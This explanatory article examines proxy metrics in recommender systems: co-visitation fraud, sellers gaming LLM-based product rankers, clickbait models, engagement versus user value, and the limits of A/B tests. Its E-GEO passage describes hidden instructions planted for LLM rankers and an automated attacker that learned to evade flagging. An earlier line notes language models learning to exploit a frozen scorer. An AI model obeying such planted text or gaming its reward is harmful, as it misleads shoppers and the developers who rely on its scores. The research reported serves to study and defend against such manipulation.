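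The exact-match reward with the ranking term had a higher hit rate than every collaborative reward in three of the four combinations of dataset and item code. The comparison for the sequence codes is not exact, because the exact-match reward used a different learning rate there. A team that cares only about offline accuracy would still have little reason to prefer a collaborative reward, even a corrected one.

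### What stored data leave open

None of these three studies showed recommendations to live users. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the top ten recommendations missed the hidden item for more than 90% of users, and the hit rate does not show whether those users would have liked something else on the list.

The number of different products in first place is not a measure of user value either. Picking a product at random for each user would put about 6,800 of the 7,819 beauty products first, far more than any system in the study, and would serve almost everybody badly. A shopper sees only her own slate, so she cannot tell that thousands of other people have the same product at the top, and she may be happy with it. The lower hit rates for less popular items suggest that people with unusual tastes would be worse off, but this is inferred from their past reviews.

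The narrower recommender could raise or lower sales. Widely liked products might sell well, in which case it could win an A/B test, or they might be like the phone case, which most of its buyers would have bought without the recommendation.

A live system would also train on the responses to its own recommendations. If it showed fewer products, the next collaborative model might give those products even higher average scores. The SASRec model is frozen, which excludes this feedback by design. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that tests on fixed datasets cannot detect such loops. In their deliberately simple simulation, recommendations change a user's preferences and optimising the measure becomes harmful. Whether and how quickly a real recommender would drift this way depends on how users respond and how often the company tries recommending other items.

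## How sellers, creators and attackers game a proxy

The language models learned to exploit SASRec's scores through training alone, on a fixed catalogue. On a live service, people also change what the recommender scores, because a higher position brings them views or sales. Without access to the model, a seller can add false visits to the browsing logs or rewrite a product description, and a video maker can choose a more misleading thumbnail.

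### False visits

Anyone who can browse a site can influence its co-occurrence counts. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) described how an attacker can promote an item by visiting it in the same sessions as carefully chosen items, until the site recommends it beside them. An attacker can also push a rival's item off recommendation lists by raising the counts for other pairs. The researchers tried the method on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, in runs of about three weeks, and concluded that an attacker could make such systems recommend the attacker's chosen items. The sites may well have changed since.

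Correcting for popularity can reduce the number of false sessions this fraud needs. In the example shop, an obscure phone case would need more than 160 false sessions with phone 1 to overtake beer in a list ranked by raw counts. If the case had five genuine sessions, none of them with phone 1, twenty false sessions would give it a lift of about 19 with phone 1, twice that of phone 2. The minimum session counts that teams use to reduce noise therefore also force attackers to create more false sessions.

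Yang and colleagues suggest publishing only rounded view counts, because attackers use exact counts to plan. They also suggest counting only visits by registered users, but a shop would then lose all its data on anonymous visitors. Sites can also look for suspicious patterns, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Inference of Suspicious Co-Visitation and Co-Rating Behaviors and Abnormality Forensics*, point out that most detection methods assume the defender already knows certain properties of the attack.

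### Descriptions written for a language model

Sellers can game text scores more directly, because they usually write the text. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) had five language models rank ten Amazon listings for each of 2,000 shopping requests, before and after another model rewrote one of the listings. When given a one-sentence instruction to make the product rank higher, the two best rewriters, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised it by just over half a place on average, while GPT-4o-mini lowered it by about a third of a place. When GPT-4.1 rewrote listings in the style of an advertisement, they fell by between 1.2 and 2.3 places, depending on which model ranked them.

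The study also tested cruder manipulation, such as invented reviews, fake awards and hidden instructions to the ranker. The ranking prompt included a short instruction to flag and demote misleading descriptions, and attacks that drew more flags tended to do worse. An automated attacker then revised its rewriting prompts over six rounds to rank well and avoid flags. At first, the rankers flagged every listing rewritten with extreme superlatives, and GPT-5 moved these listings down by 4.1 places on average. After the revisions, every ranker flagged fewer than 8% of these listings, and GPT-5 moved them up by half a place.

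Bagga and colleagues conclude from the revised prompts, which called for facts and a neutral tone, that the rankers reward better content rather than manipulation. That is plausible, but a low flag rate only shows that the rankers detected few problems. The study did not measure whether shoppers chose better products, and any places one listing gains in the ranking are lost by its competitors.

A dedicated detector may protect rankings better than an instruction in the prompt. *SCI-Defense* (2026) tests one that looks for manipulative persuasion. In its tests, manipulated Amazon products reached the top three in 6.0% of 2,400 attacks with the detector in place, compared with 7.1% of queries when nobody attacked.

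These experiments changed one listing at a time. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated many writers adapting to the same ranker over 20 rounds, in six domains from retail to news. In each round, a language model ranked the documents, and a statistical model identified the five features, such as length or readability, that best distinguished the top 10%. Another language model then rewrote about 29% of the remaining documents to resemble the top 10% on those features.

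Resemblance to the winners became a poorer guide to a document's quality, as scored by a separate language model. The rank correlation between the two was weak from the start, and it fell in all six domains, by 0.07 on average. In retail it fell from 0.11 to 0.06, but it hardly changed there when the writers adapted to randomly chosen features instead. The documents did not generally get worse, since average quality stayed about the same in several domains and rose in retail.

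### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Creators can adapt to engagement scores by changing what they make. In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, reports that a like counted for one point, an emoji reaction for five and a significant comment for 30. Under this rule, a post that starts an argument can easily outscore one that people simply enjoy.

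That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while other material struggled, and that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to make bad content. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%.

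This is good evidence that some publishers and parties believed the rule rewarded hostility and acted on that belief, but weaker evidence of how much the rule changed Facebook as a whole. The Polish figure is a party's own estimate, and BuzzFeed, which had lost traffic, had an interest in blaming the algorithm. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a shift among US party pages late in 2018, but the researchers could not establish its cause without access to the algorithm.

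Facebook had anticipated one kind of gaming and said in 2018 that it would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting, as MarTech's *Facebook algorithm change* reports. But demoting such bait does little about sincere posts that make people furious. In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the weight on predicted comments and reshares further down a chain of sharing, but only for civic and health content. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Mark Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it materially reduced interactions.

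Video generators make it cheaper to produce videos tailored to a ranking rule. *After One-Click Video* (2026) models a platform that tries out new videos on a small audience before promoting them. In this model, if the volume of new videos triples and all the added ones are mass-produced to just pass the trial, good videos make up only about 7% of the top pool. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that every added video passes.

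### A model of clickbait and quality

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who can invest in both. Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality q and its amount of clickbait g. In their simplest example,

engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

value to the user = q − g/t + α

Here γ is the cost of clickbait relative to quality (at least 0 and below 1), t is the user's tolerance for clickbait, and α is the value to the user of an item with neither clickbait nor quality. The platform shows the item with the highest engagement among those whose value to the user is at least zero. A creator gains 1 if their item is shown. The solution is an equilibrium, in which no creator can do better by changing strategy alone.

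Suppose there are two creators, all users are alike, t and α are both 1, and clickbait takes no effort to add. Each creator adds clickbait until the user is almost ready to leave, which happens when the amount of clickbait, g, equals the item's quality, q, plus 1. The higher-quality item therefore also has more clickbait. A creator has to invest in quality to win, and in equilibrium each one picks a quality at random between 0 and 1. The better item has an average quality of two-thirds, but its clickbait cancels out all of its value to the user.

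The table compares this case with one where clickbait costs half as much as quality, and with two other ranking rules. The figures are averages for the item shown.

| Ranking rule | Quality | Clickbait | Value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement, free clickbait | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Engagement, clickbait at half the cost of quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Quality alone | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
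| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking by engagement is worse for users here than choosing at random, because random choice gives creators no reason to add clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever all users are alike and α is positive. They also prove that making clickbait harder to produce lowers the average quality that users see, since creators then spend part of their effort on clickbait. They suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking rules, which would make gaming easier. But higher quality need not benefit users, since the table shows that they get higher quality but slightly less value when clickbait takes no effort.

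The results can reverse when users differ in their tolerance for clickbait. In some cases, engagement ranking serves users better than random choice. In others, it produces less engagement than ranking by quality does. The model also assumes that users can tell what an item is worth to them before they consume it, which real clickbait is designed to prevent.

The paper checked the model against survey data on tweets shown to 1,730 people. Angrier tweets had slightly more favourites, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support for the model, because the paper uses favourites as a proxy for quality, and favourites are themselves a form of engagement.

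### Why a user-level A/B test misses adaptation

A user-level test applies the new ranking rule to some users, but creators publish to everyone. Suppose a more provocative style of post would get 50% more views under the new rule and 5% fewer under the old one. While the test covers 1% of users, a creator who switched would lose about 4.5% of her views. After a full launch, she would gain 50%. Switching would increase her views only once the new rule covered more than about 9% of users.

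Running the test on half the users would give a creator a reason to switch to provocative posts, but those posts could then reach both groups, and any harm the groups share would drop out of the comparison. In Facebook's tests in August 2018, the new ranking mostly improved the number of daily users, but many users surveyed that summer said the quality of their feeds had declined. If the tests compared people with and without the new ranking, both groups were choosing from posts by publishers who had already had months to adapt.

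Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the resulting error as

Bias(ρ) = τ_exp(ρ) − τ\*

where ρ is the share of users who get the new policy, τ_exp(ρ) is the effect the test estimates, and τ\* is the effect of a full launch after everyone has adjusted. The authors, who work at the games platform Roblox, expect the bias usually to favour the old policy, because creators have not yet learned to make the most of the new one. In their main example, a new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests before each of two launches, but a positive effect afterwards. Creators had updated their thumbnails to suit the format, although the recommender may also have amplified whatever it favoured. For a proxy that is easy to game, the bias could go the other way, because the test would measure the new policy before people had learned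 to exploit it.

### Experiments on creators

To observe adaptation directly, a platform has to randomise creators as well as users. Most such experiments give some creators more attention and record how much they produce:

- At Facebook, 2% of producers received wider distribution to their followers. They got 26% more likes and 9% more comments, but posted only 0.19% more, according to *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022).
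- On an Asian short-video platform, small creators who received 266% more exposure made 5.87% more videos, with no loss of quality, as Hu, Huang and Zhang found in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*.
- Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, analysed an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users. One extra like, reply or retweet led the average user to spend 8.4 more seconds on the site over two weeks, while each of the most responsive 1% spent over two minutes more.

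None of these studies measures how creators respond to a new ranking rule. Attention may encourage a creator to post more without changing what she posts. Mummalaneni and colleagues also note that boosting every creator equally would leave the ranking unchanged, so the average effect does not predict the result of boosting everyone.

*User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on Instagram Reels with two groups, each containing 3% of creators and 3% of users. Users saw videos only from creators in their own group, and nobody else saw those creators' videos, so each creator faced a single policy. The policy being tested adjusted how widely new videos could spread in each part of the audience, giving more weight to users whose rate of liking videos had fallen.

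Over three weeks, the like rate rose by 1.13%. The number of popular creators active each day changed by −0.2% in the first week, +0.24% in the second and +0.48% in the third. Yao and colleagues suggest that most creators may have needed more time to respond. The trend is consistent with slow adaptation, but a count of active creators does not show whether their videos got better or more sensational.

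### When adaptation improves content

Adaptation is useful if the easiest way to raise a score is to improve what is being scored. A seller who learns that a language model favours concrete details may add the dimensions that buyers need. Even in the clickbait model, competition for engagement makes creators invest in quality that they would not provide if content were chosen at random.

Platforms can strengthen this incentive through the trials they give newcomers. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) shows that the strength of the incentive depends on how much a small gain in quality raises the chance of passing. Suppose 20 people see a new video, and extra work would raise the chance that each of them likes it from 50% to 60%. If the video needs 11 likes to pass, the extra work raises its chance of passing from 41% to 76%. If it needs only five, it will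 almost certainly pass without the extra work, and if it needs 18, it will almost certainly fail even with it, so the creator has little reason to do the work. But if a misleading thumbnail can raise the chance of a like by the same amount with less effort, a threshold of 11 gives creators an incentive to use the thumbnail instead.

A company can try to predict how creators will respond to a rule before launching it. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) proposes an audit that calculates what creators would produce if each sought as much exposure as possible under the rule. The audit could reveal a bad incentive that a user-level test would miss, provided that real creators respond roughly as the model assumes.

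## The gap between what users do and what they value

Engagement, which includes clicks, comments and watch time, is better evidence of what users value than co-occurrence because it records how people respond to actual recommendations. But it is still only a proxy, since people also click on things they regret and reply to posts they wish they hadn't seen. Facebook's 2018 ranking change rewarded reactions and comments, yet many users said their feeds had got worse.

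Platforms rely on user behavior as a proxy partly because a broad aim such as keeping users entertained does not determine which post to show a particular person at a particular moment, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) points out.

### One score from many predictions

A ranking model usually predicts several kinds of engagement, and the platform adds the predictions together with a weight on each. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, give TikTok's formula from leaked documents:

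score = P(like) × w_like + P(comment) × w_comment + E[playtime] × w_playtime + P(play) × w_play

Here P is a predicted probability, E[playtime] is the expected viewing time and each w is a weight. Some platforms also subtract points for predicted bad reactions. For example, X's feed favours posts that a user will probably like and avoids ones that will probably make her block the author, according to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026).

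The weights can matter as much as the predictions. In this invented example, a like always has a weight of 1:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Political insult | 8% | 5% | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The insult ranks above the photo once a reply counts more than three times as much as a like, even though the posts and the user's reactions are the same. Teams train the individual predictions on real responses, but people choose the weights, so the total is still a pseudo-utility.

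There is no agreed way to choose the weights that a ranking system gives to different signals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. A company that wants the weights that maximise long-term retention can test only a few combinations, because each test has to be large and long. Estimates from past behaviour are more precise but biased by unmeasured differences between users. Employees rely on A/B tests, surveys and their own judgement. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that platforms often change the weights.

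Milli and colleagues derive the weights on user behaviours that are best for users in a simple model with two items, one better than the other. A behaviour's value-faithfulness, VF, is how much more likely the user is to do it with the better item. If σ² is the variance of the error in predicting that behaviour, its ideal weight is proportional to VF/σ². Suppose a like separates good items from bad ones twice as well as a click does, but its prediction error has four times the variance because likes are rarer. The like should then get half the weight of the click. So even a platform that cares only about its users may have good reason to rely on clicks. But to use the formula, it needs some other measure of value to estimate each behaviour's VF.

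### How engagement can rise while utility falls

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a platform that wants to please its users can harm them by maximising engagement. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have wished someone would take the bowl away.

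In their model, each user has two sides. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 plans ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Three numbers describe the content:

- Value, v, is an item's average benefit to system 2 while it is still interested.
- Span, q, is the probability after each item that system 2 wants to continue.
- Moreishness, p, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user automatically goes on to the next one.

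Every item also costs the user W, the benefit of whatever else she could have been doing.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net benefit of v − W. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but the user keeps going until an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. The expected session length T and utility S are therefore

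T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If S would be negative, the user doesn't open it, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, so that a user guided only by system 2 would consume ten items per session on average. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

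| Moreishness | Items per session | Utility per session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

A team that tested these changes one at a time would see engagement rise by half and then suddenly collapse. But longer sessions can also come with higher utility. If the team left moreishness at zero and raised the span until system 2 wanted 15 items, sessions would again grow from 10 items to 15, and utility would rise from 5 to 7.5. Because sessions grow by the same amount in both cases, the team couldn't tell them apart from session lengths alone, even by training a model on them.

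Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness is not always harmful. If value rises with moreishness, utility can increase at first and fall only later. Engagement can also mislead when users have no impulsive side. Suppose a good repair video has a value of 3 and a span of 0.5. The user watches two items on average and gains 4. With a long-winded series that has a value of 1.3 and a span of 0.9, she watches ten items on average but gains only 3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value.

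They also show when maximising engagement is safe. Suppose moreishness never exceeds α and the value of all the available content is within β of some number v₀. The user then loses at most

2βT\* + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T\* is the session length with the content that is best for her. If v₀ is 1.5, T\* is 10, α is 0.1 and β is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.37, compared with a best possible utility of about 5. If β is 0.1, the limit rises to 2.18, because a small difference in value adds up over every item in the session.

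In this model, return visits are more informative than session length because system 2 decides whether to come back. They are still an incomplete guide, since a user with a utility of 1 in the table keeps returning even though less moreish content would have given her 5. The model also assumes that she accurately predicts how much she will get out of each visit and that the content never changes her tastes.

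### When every choice counts the same

A second model, in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024), assumes that users have perfect self-control and always choose the best option in front of them. But engagement records only whether a user chose something, not how much she liked it.

On each visit, the platform shows two items and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have a basic value of 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few fans and −1 to everybody else, so that their average value is zero. If 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them. Every option's value also varies randomly from visit to visit. For two items with basic values V₁ and V₂, this gives

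chance of choosing an item = (e^V₁ + e^V₂) / (1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

average utility = ln(1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

A user shown two popular items chooses one 84% of the time and has an average utility of 1.86. Replacing one of them with a niche item lowers these figures to 76% and 1.41 for a non-fan, but raises them to almost 100% and about 99 for a fan. Finding a fan therefore adds only 16 percentage points to that person's engagement, and if fans are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item. Yet finding all the fans would raise average utility across all users by about 1 per visit.

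The paper's alternative policy starts with one item of each type. It switches to two popular items when the user's choices suggest that she is not a fan, usually after a single visit. The table compares this policy with always showing popular items, in the limit where fans are extremely rare. The discount factor is how much each visit counts relative to the one before.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
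| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (only the first visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A real platform should not expect gains of 53%, because this figure depends on fans valuing the niche item extraordinarily highly. If a niche item were worth only 3 to the 1% who liked it, showing it to them would raise average utility by less than 1%. In simulations with a wider range of tastes, Besbes and colleagues found a conflict between engagement and utility only when people who valued niche items were rare enough. More generally, a slate lets a platform experiment with little loss to users, since a user who dislikes the unusual item can still pick the popular one.

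### Asking users

Platforms can also ask users what they value. In January 2026, Meta described how it does this for Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos. Each day it picks viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

Meta first compared users' answers with its existing rules for guessing their interests. Of the videos the rules identified as a match, 48.3% were a match according to the user, a measure called precision. Meta then trained a small model to predict the answers, which raised precision to 63.2% and recall from 45.4% to 66.1%.

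The new model takes the main ranking model's engagement predictions as inputs, so it works partly by learning which behaviours go with a good rating. The ranking system modestly boosts videos with a high predicted rating and demotes those with a low one. In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

Meta still judged success partly by engagement and retention, and says that every way it tried using the model improved its main retention metric. It is unclear whether Meta would have launched a version that raised ratings but reduced viewing. The survey question also covers only part of what users value. Someone can truthfully say that celebrity gossip matches her interests and still regret staying up an extra hour to watch it.

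Kuaishou asks a broader question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and offers "uncertain" as one of three answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of video views and that under 2% of those users respond, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. To keep the behavioural data from outweighing these answers, the team gave the ranking model a separate set of parameters that learns only from the survey, then trained the main ranking towards the preferences those parameters had learned.

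The survey answers largely agreed with behaviour. Satisfied users liked and engaged with a video more than they usually did, and dissatisfied users did so less. In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app, the new model raised the survey's satisfaction measure by 0.93% and 0.53%, and watch time by 0.56% and 0.46%. Together with Meta's results, this is good evidence that some changes improve both engagement and what users say about their recommendations.

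### Do engagement-ranked feeds show people what they want?

An audit can examine a feed without the platform's internal data. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

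People rated tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking slightly higher overall than tweets ranked by recency, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD). But for political tweets, where provocation is a common reason to respond, they rated the engagement-ranked ones 0.18 SD lower. Twitter's ranking also favoured tweets that expressed anger (by 0.47 SD) and hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 SD).

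The researchers then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by that user's answers. The top ten were less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Users may therefore want a feed that is pleasant for them but no fairer to anyone else. However, such a small set of tweets may have contained few civil posts from the other side to promote.

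*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the feeds of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 with the broader values those users said they held. A language model labelled which of 19 basic human values, such as caring or tradition, each post expressed, and the researchers used rank correlation to compare these labels with each user's stated values. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's ranking promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

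Different kinds of engagement matched people's values to different degrees:

| Behaviour | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they disagree with and that the ranking then shows them more posts like those. They cite code from 2023 in which a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. At that weight, the political insult in the earlier example would score three times as high as the holiday photo.

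This explanation is plausible but untested. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, and the data on participants' own behaviour cover only 961 actions by 149 people. Users may also be glad to have read a post that expresses unfamiliar values.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what people saw over time, which neither audit did. They used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, which promoted material such as constructive posts or reliable news. On average, the alternatives increased active time by 0.32 minutes a day on X and reduced it by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, but users reported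 slightly fewer positive experiences and no change in well-being.

On average, users in the experiment spent more time on X but reported slightly worse experiences. These averages combine five quite different rankings, so the people who spent longer on X may not be the ones who had worse experiences. The extension also worked only on desktop computers. Even so, the results suggest that a ranking designed to be good for people may not please them.

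### How far to trust the answers

Surveys are biased too, partly because of who responds. Suppose 10,000 people see a satisfaction question and 60% of them are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied and 2% of the dissatisfied respond, the platform gets 60 positive answers and 80 negative ones, and concludes that only 43% are satisfied. Meta weights its answers to correct for non-response, but weighting works only if the platform has data on whatever makes some people more likely to answer. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so its surveys miss people who swipe away immediately.

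People may also answer surveys as the user they would like to be. Someone who says she wants more documentaries may never finish one, and economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements for this reason. Platforms can also survey only a tiny share of views, so they rank mostly by predicted answers. One company at the workshop reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions and the real answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation in those answers. Five of the seven platforms there still used such surveys.

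Behavioural data is plentiful and reflects real choices about how to spend time. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and that those users spend substantially less time on the platform and are less likely to keep returning than users with engagement-ranked feeds. This suggests that engagement ranking does not make most people miserable, unless they have trouble staying away. But a small share of users produces most of the likes and comments, so behavioural data is a biased sample, while a platform can at least choose at random whom to survey.

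Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the few available survey answers to find out when engagement can be trusted. A platform could check whether changes that increase engagement also tend to raise survey ratings, or whether people are happier after longer sessions. In their model, the longest sessions are the most satisfying if span is greater than moreishness, but if moreishness is greater, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer. Meta's and Kuaishou's changes seem to pass the first check. But the companies chose which launches to publicise, and a company that launches only changes that raise engagement will rarely have a case to report in which users were happier but watched less.

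## What an A/B test can and cannot show

A company that launches only what wins an A/B test relies on the test to catch bad proxies. A sound test gives strong evidence of whether a new policy changed the average of the chosen metric during the test, compared with the old policy. Because assignment is random, this evidence is equally good whether the policy came from a careful theory or a lucky guess. But the company wants to predict what will happen after a full launch, often over a year or more, and that prediction requires assumptions that often fail in recommender systems.

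### Stable conditions and separate groups

One assumption is stationarity, which Rohde describes as stability in the kinds of users who arrive and in how they respond to recommendations. A shop that tests a policy in December, when many people buy presents, may get a different result in February.

An A/B test also assumes that one user's policy does not affect another user's results. This is part of what statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), and they call a violation of it interference. Rohde contrasts recommenders with drug trials, where giving one patient a pill does nothing to a patient on the placebo. Vaccines are an exception, since they can protect people who did not get them. On a streaming service, a user in group B may tell a friend in group A about a film that the new policy recommended.

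One person may also have two accounts, one in each group, which usually makes the policies look more alike than they are. If a fifth of the people in each group split their time evenly between the two policies, and everyone else sees only one, the test will measure a true effect of 1% as about 0.8%.

### What the averages leave out

The standard analysis reduces a test's logs to one average per group. Rohde calls this "marginalizing before conditioning" because the analyst averages away the details before using them to explain the outcome. Suppose half of all recommendations are for new films, and policy B is 3% better than policy A on those and 1% worse on old ones. B is then 1% better overall. A third policy that used B for new films and A for old ones might beat A by 1.5%, but an analyst who saw only the two averages would have no reason to try it.

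Teams can recover some of this by comparing types of user. *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* (2026) describes two tests in which the average result hid differences between users. In one, with about 20 million users, engineers changed the training weights to emphasise newer titles. The change worked better for highly engaged users and recent joiners. In the other, with about 15 million users, they gave the recommender more features for newly launching titles. That change worked better for less engaged users and long-standing ones. In both tests, applying the change only to users selected by a rule led to significantly higher engagement than applying it to everybody or to nobody.

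Even with millions of users, the raw results for 100 types of user were so noisy that the researchers had to smooth them to see a pattern. Dividing a test into 100 equal parts makes each part's standard error ten times as large. In the shop example from the first section, the standard error would rise from 0.064 to 0.64 percentage points, three times the effect the shop was trying to measure. Matching policies to users in this way also helps a team choose only between policies it has already tested.

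The standard analysis also wastes data when the two policies often make the same choice. If A and B show the same slate 90% of the time, any difference in the immediate responses to those slates is due to chance, but it adds noise to the comparison. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) proposes estimators that use the similarity between the policies' choices. They are much more precise than the ordinary difference in averages when the policies are similar, and equal to it when there is no useful overlap.

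A more precise comparison still doesn't show why one policy did better. Kuaishou's advertising test, for instance, did not isolate the effect of the similarity score. To find the cause, a team has to run further tests that change one part at a time, and it needs an idea of which part to change.

### Short tests and long-term goals

Companies mostly run short tests and extrapolate. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a one-day workshop on this problem with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year. The paper cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most tests lasted two weeks or less. Yet the workshop participants all agreed that platforms prioritise longer-term business outcomes, which they usually monitor quarterly or yearly.

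Most participants did not think effects often change sign between the short and the long run. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The most systematic evidence comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied 200 tests of personalisation algorithms, which compared 1,098 new versions with a control. They used each test's first 14 days to predict its average daily result over 63 days. The prediction and the actual result would have led to the same launch decision about 95% of the time.

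That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most versions did not deserve a launch under either rule. Of the versions that the 14-day prediction would have launched, 79% also had a significantly positive result at 63 days. But the prediction found only 65% of the versions that the 63-day result would have launched. Together with the 95% agreement, these figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 versions:

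| | 63-day result: launch | 63-day result: do not launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day prediction: launch | 62 | 17 |
| 14-day prediction: do not launch | 34 | 887 |

A team that never launched anything would therefore have agreed with the 63-day result about 90% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which builds in some agreement. But a team following the prediction would never have launched a version that was significantly harmful at 63 days. Zhang and colleagues argue that the missed launches are acceptable in exchange for faster tests. A company could make up for them by running about 53% more tests, and two-week tests might allow up to four times as many. This assumes that extra tests take few resources and that the gains from separate launches add up.

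The size of an effect changes more often than its sign. In a Pinterest test that ran for more than a year, the effect of notification badges on daily users fell from 7% to 2.5%. Other effects grow over time. Sigerson and colleagues say that a ranking change on social media may take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect then closes half of the remaining gap each month, a test would measure only about 15% of the eventual effect on day 7 and 28% on day 14, so a worthwhile improvement could easily be too small to detect in the first two weeks. The audio service Pandora found that the effects of changing the number of adverts could more than double between two months and a year.

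### Where the sign reverses

The workshop identified three areas where reversals are more likely: changes to content quality or relevance, heavy monetisation in games, and some pricing tests. The best-known cases concern quality, and several of them come from Cunningham and colleagues:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook sent people only the notifications most relevant to them | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
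| Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users | After one month, they saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures | After two years, they were less active overall |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in a group without the change |

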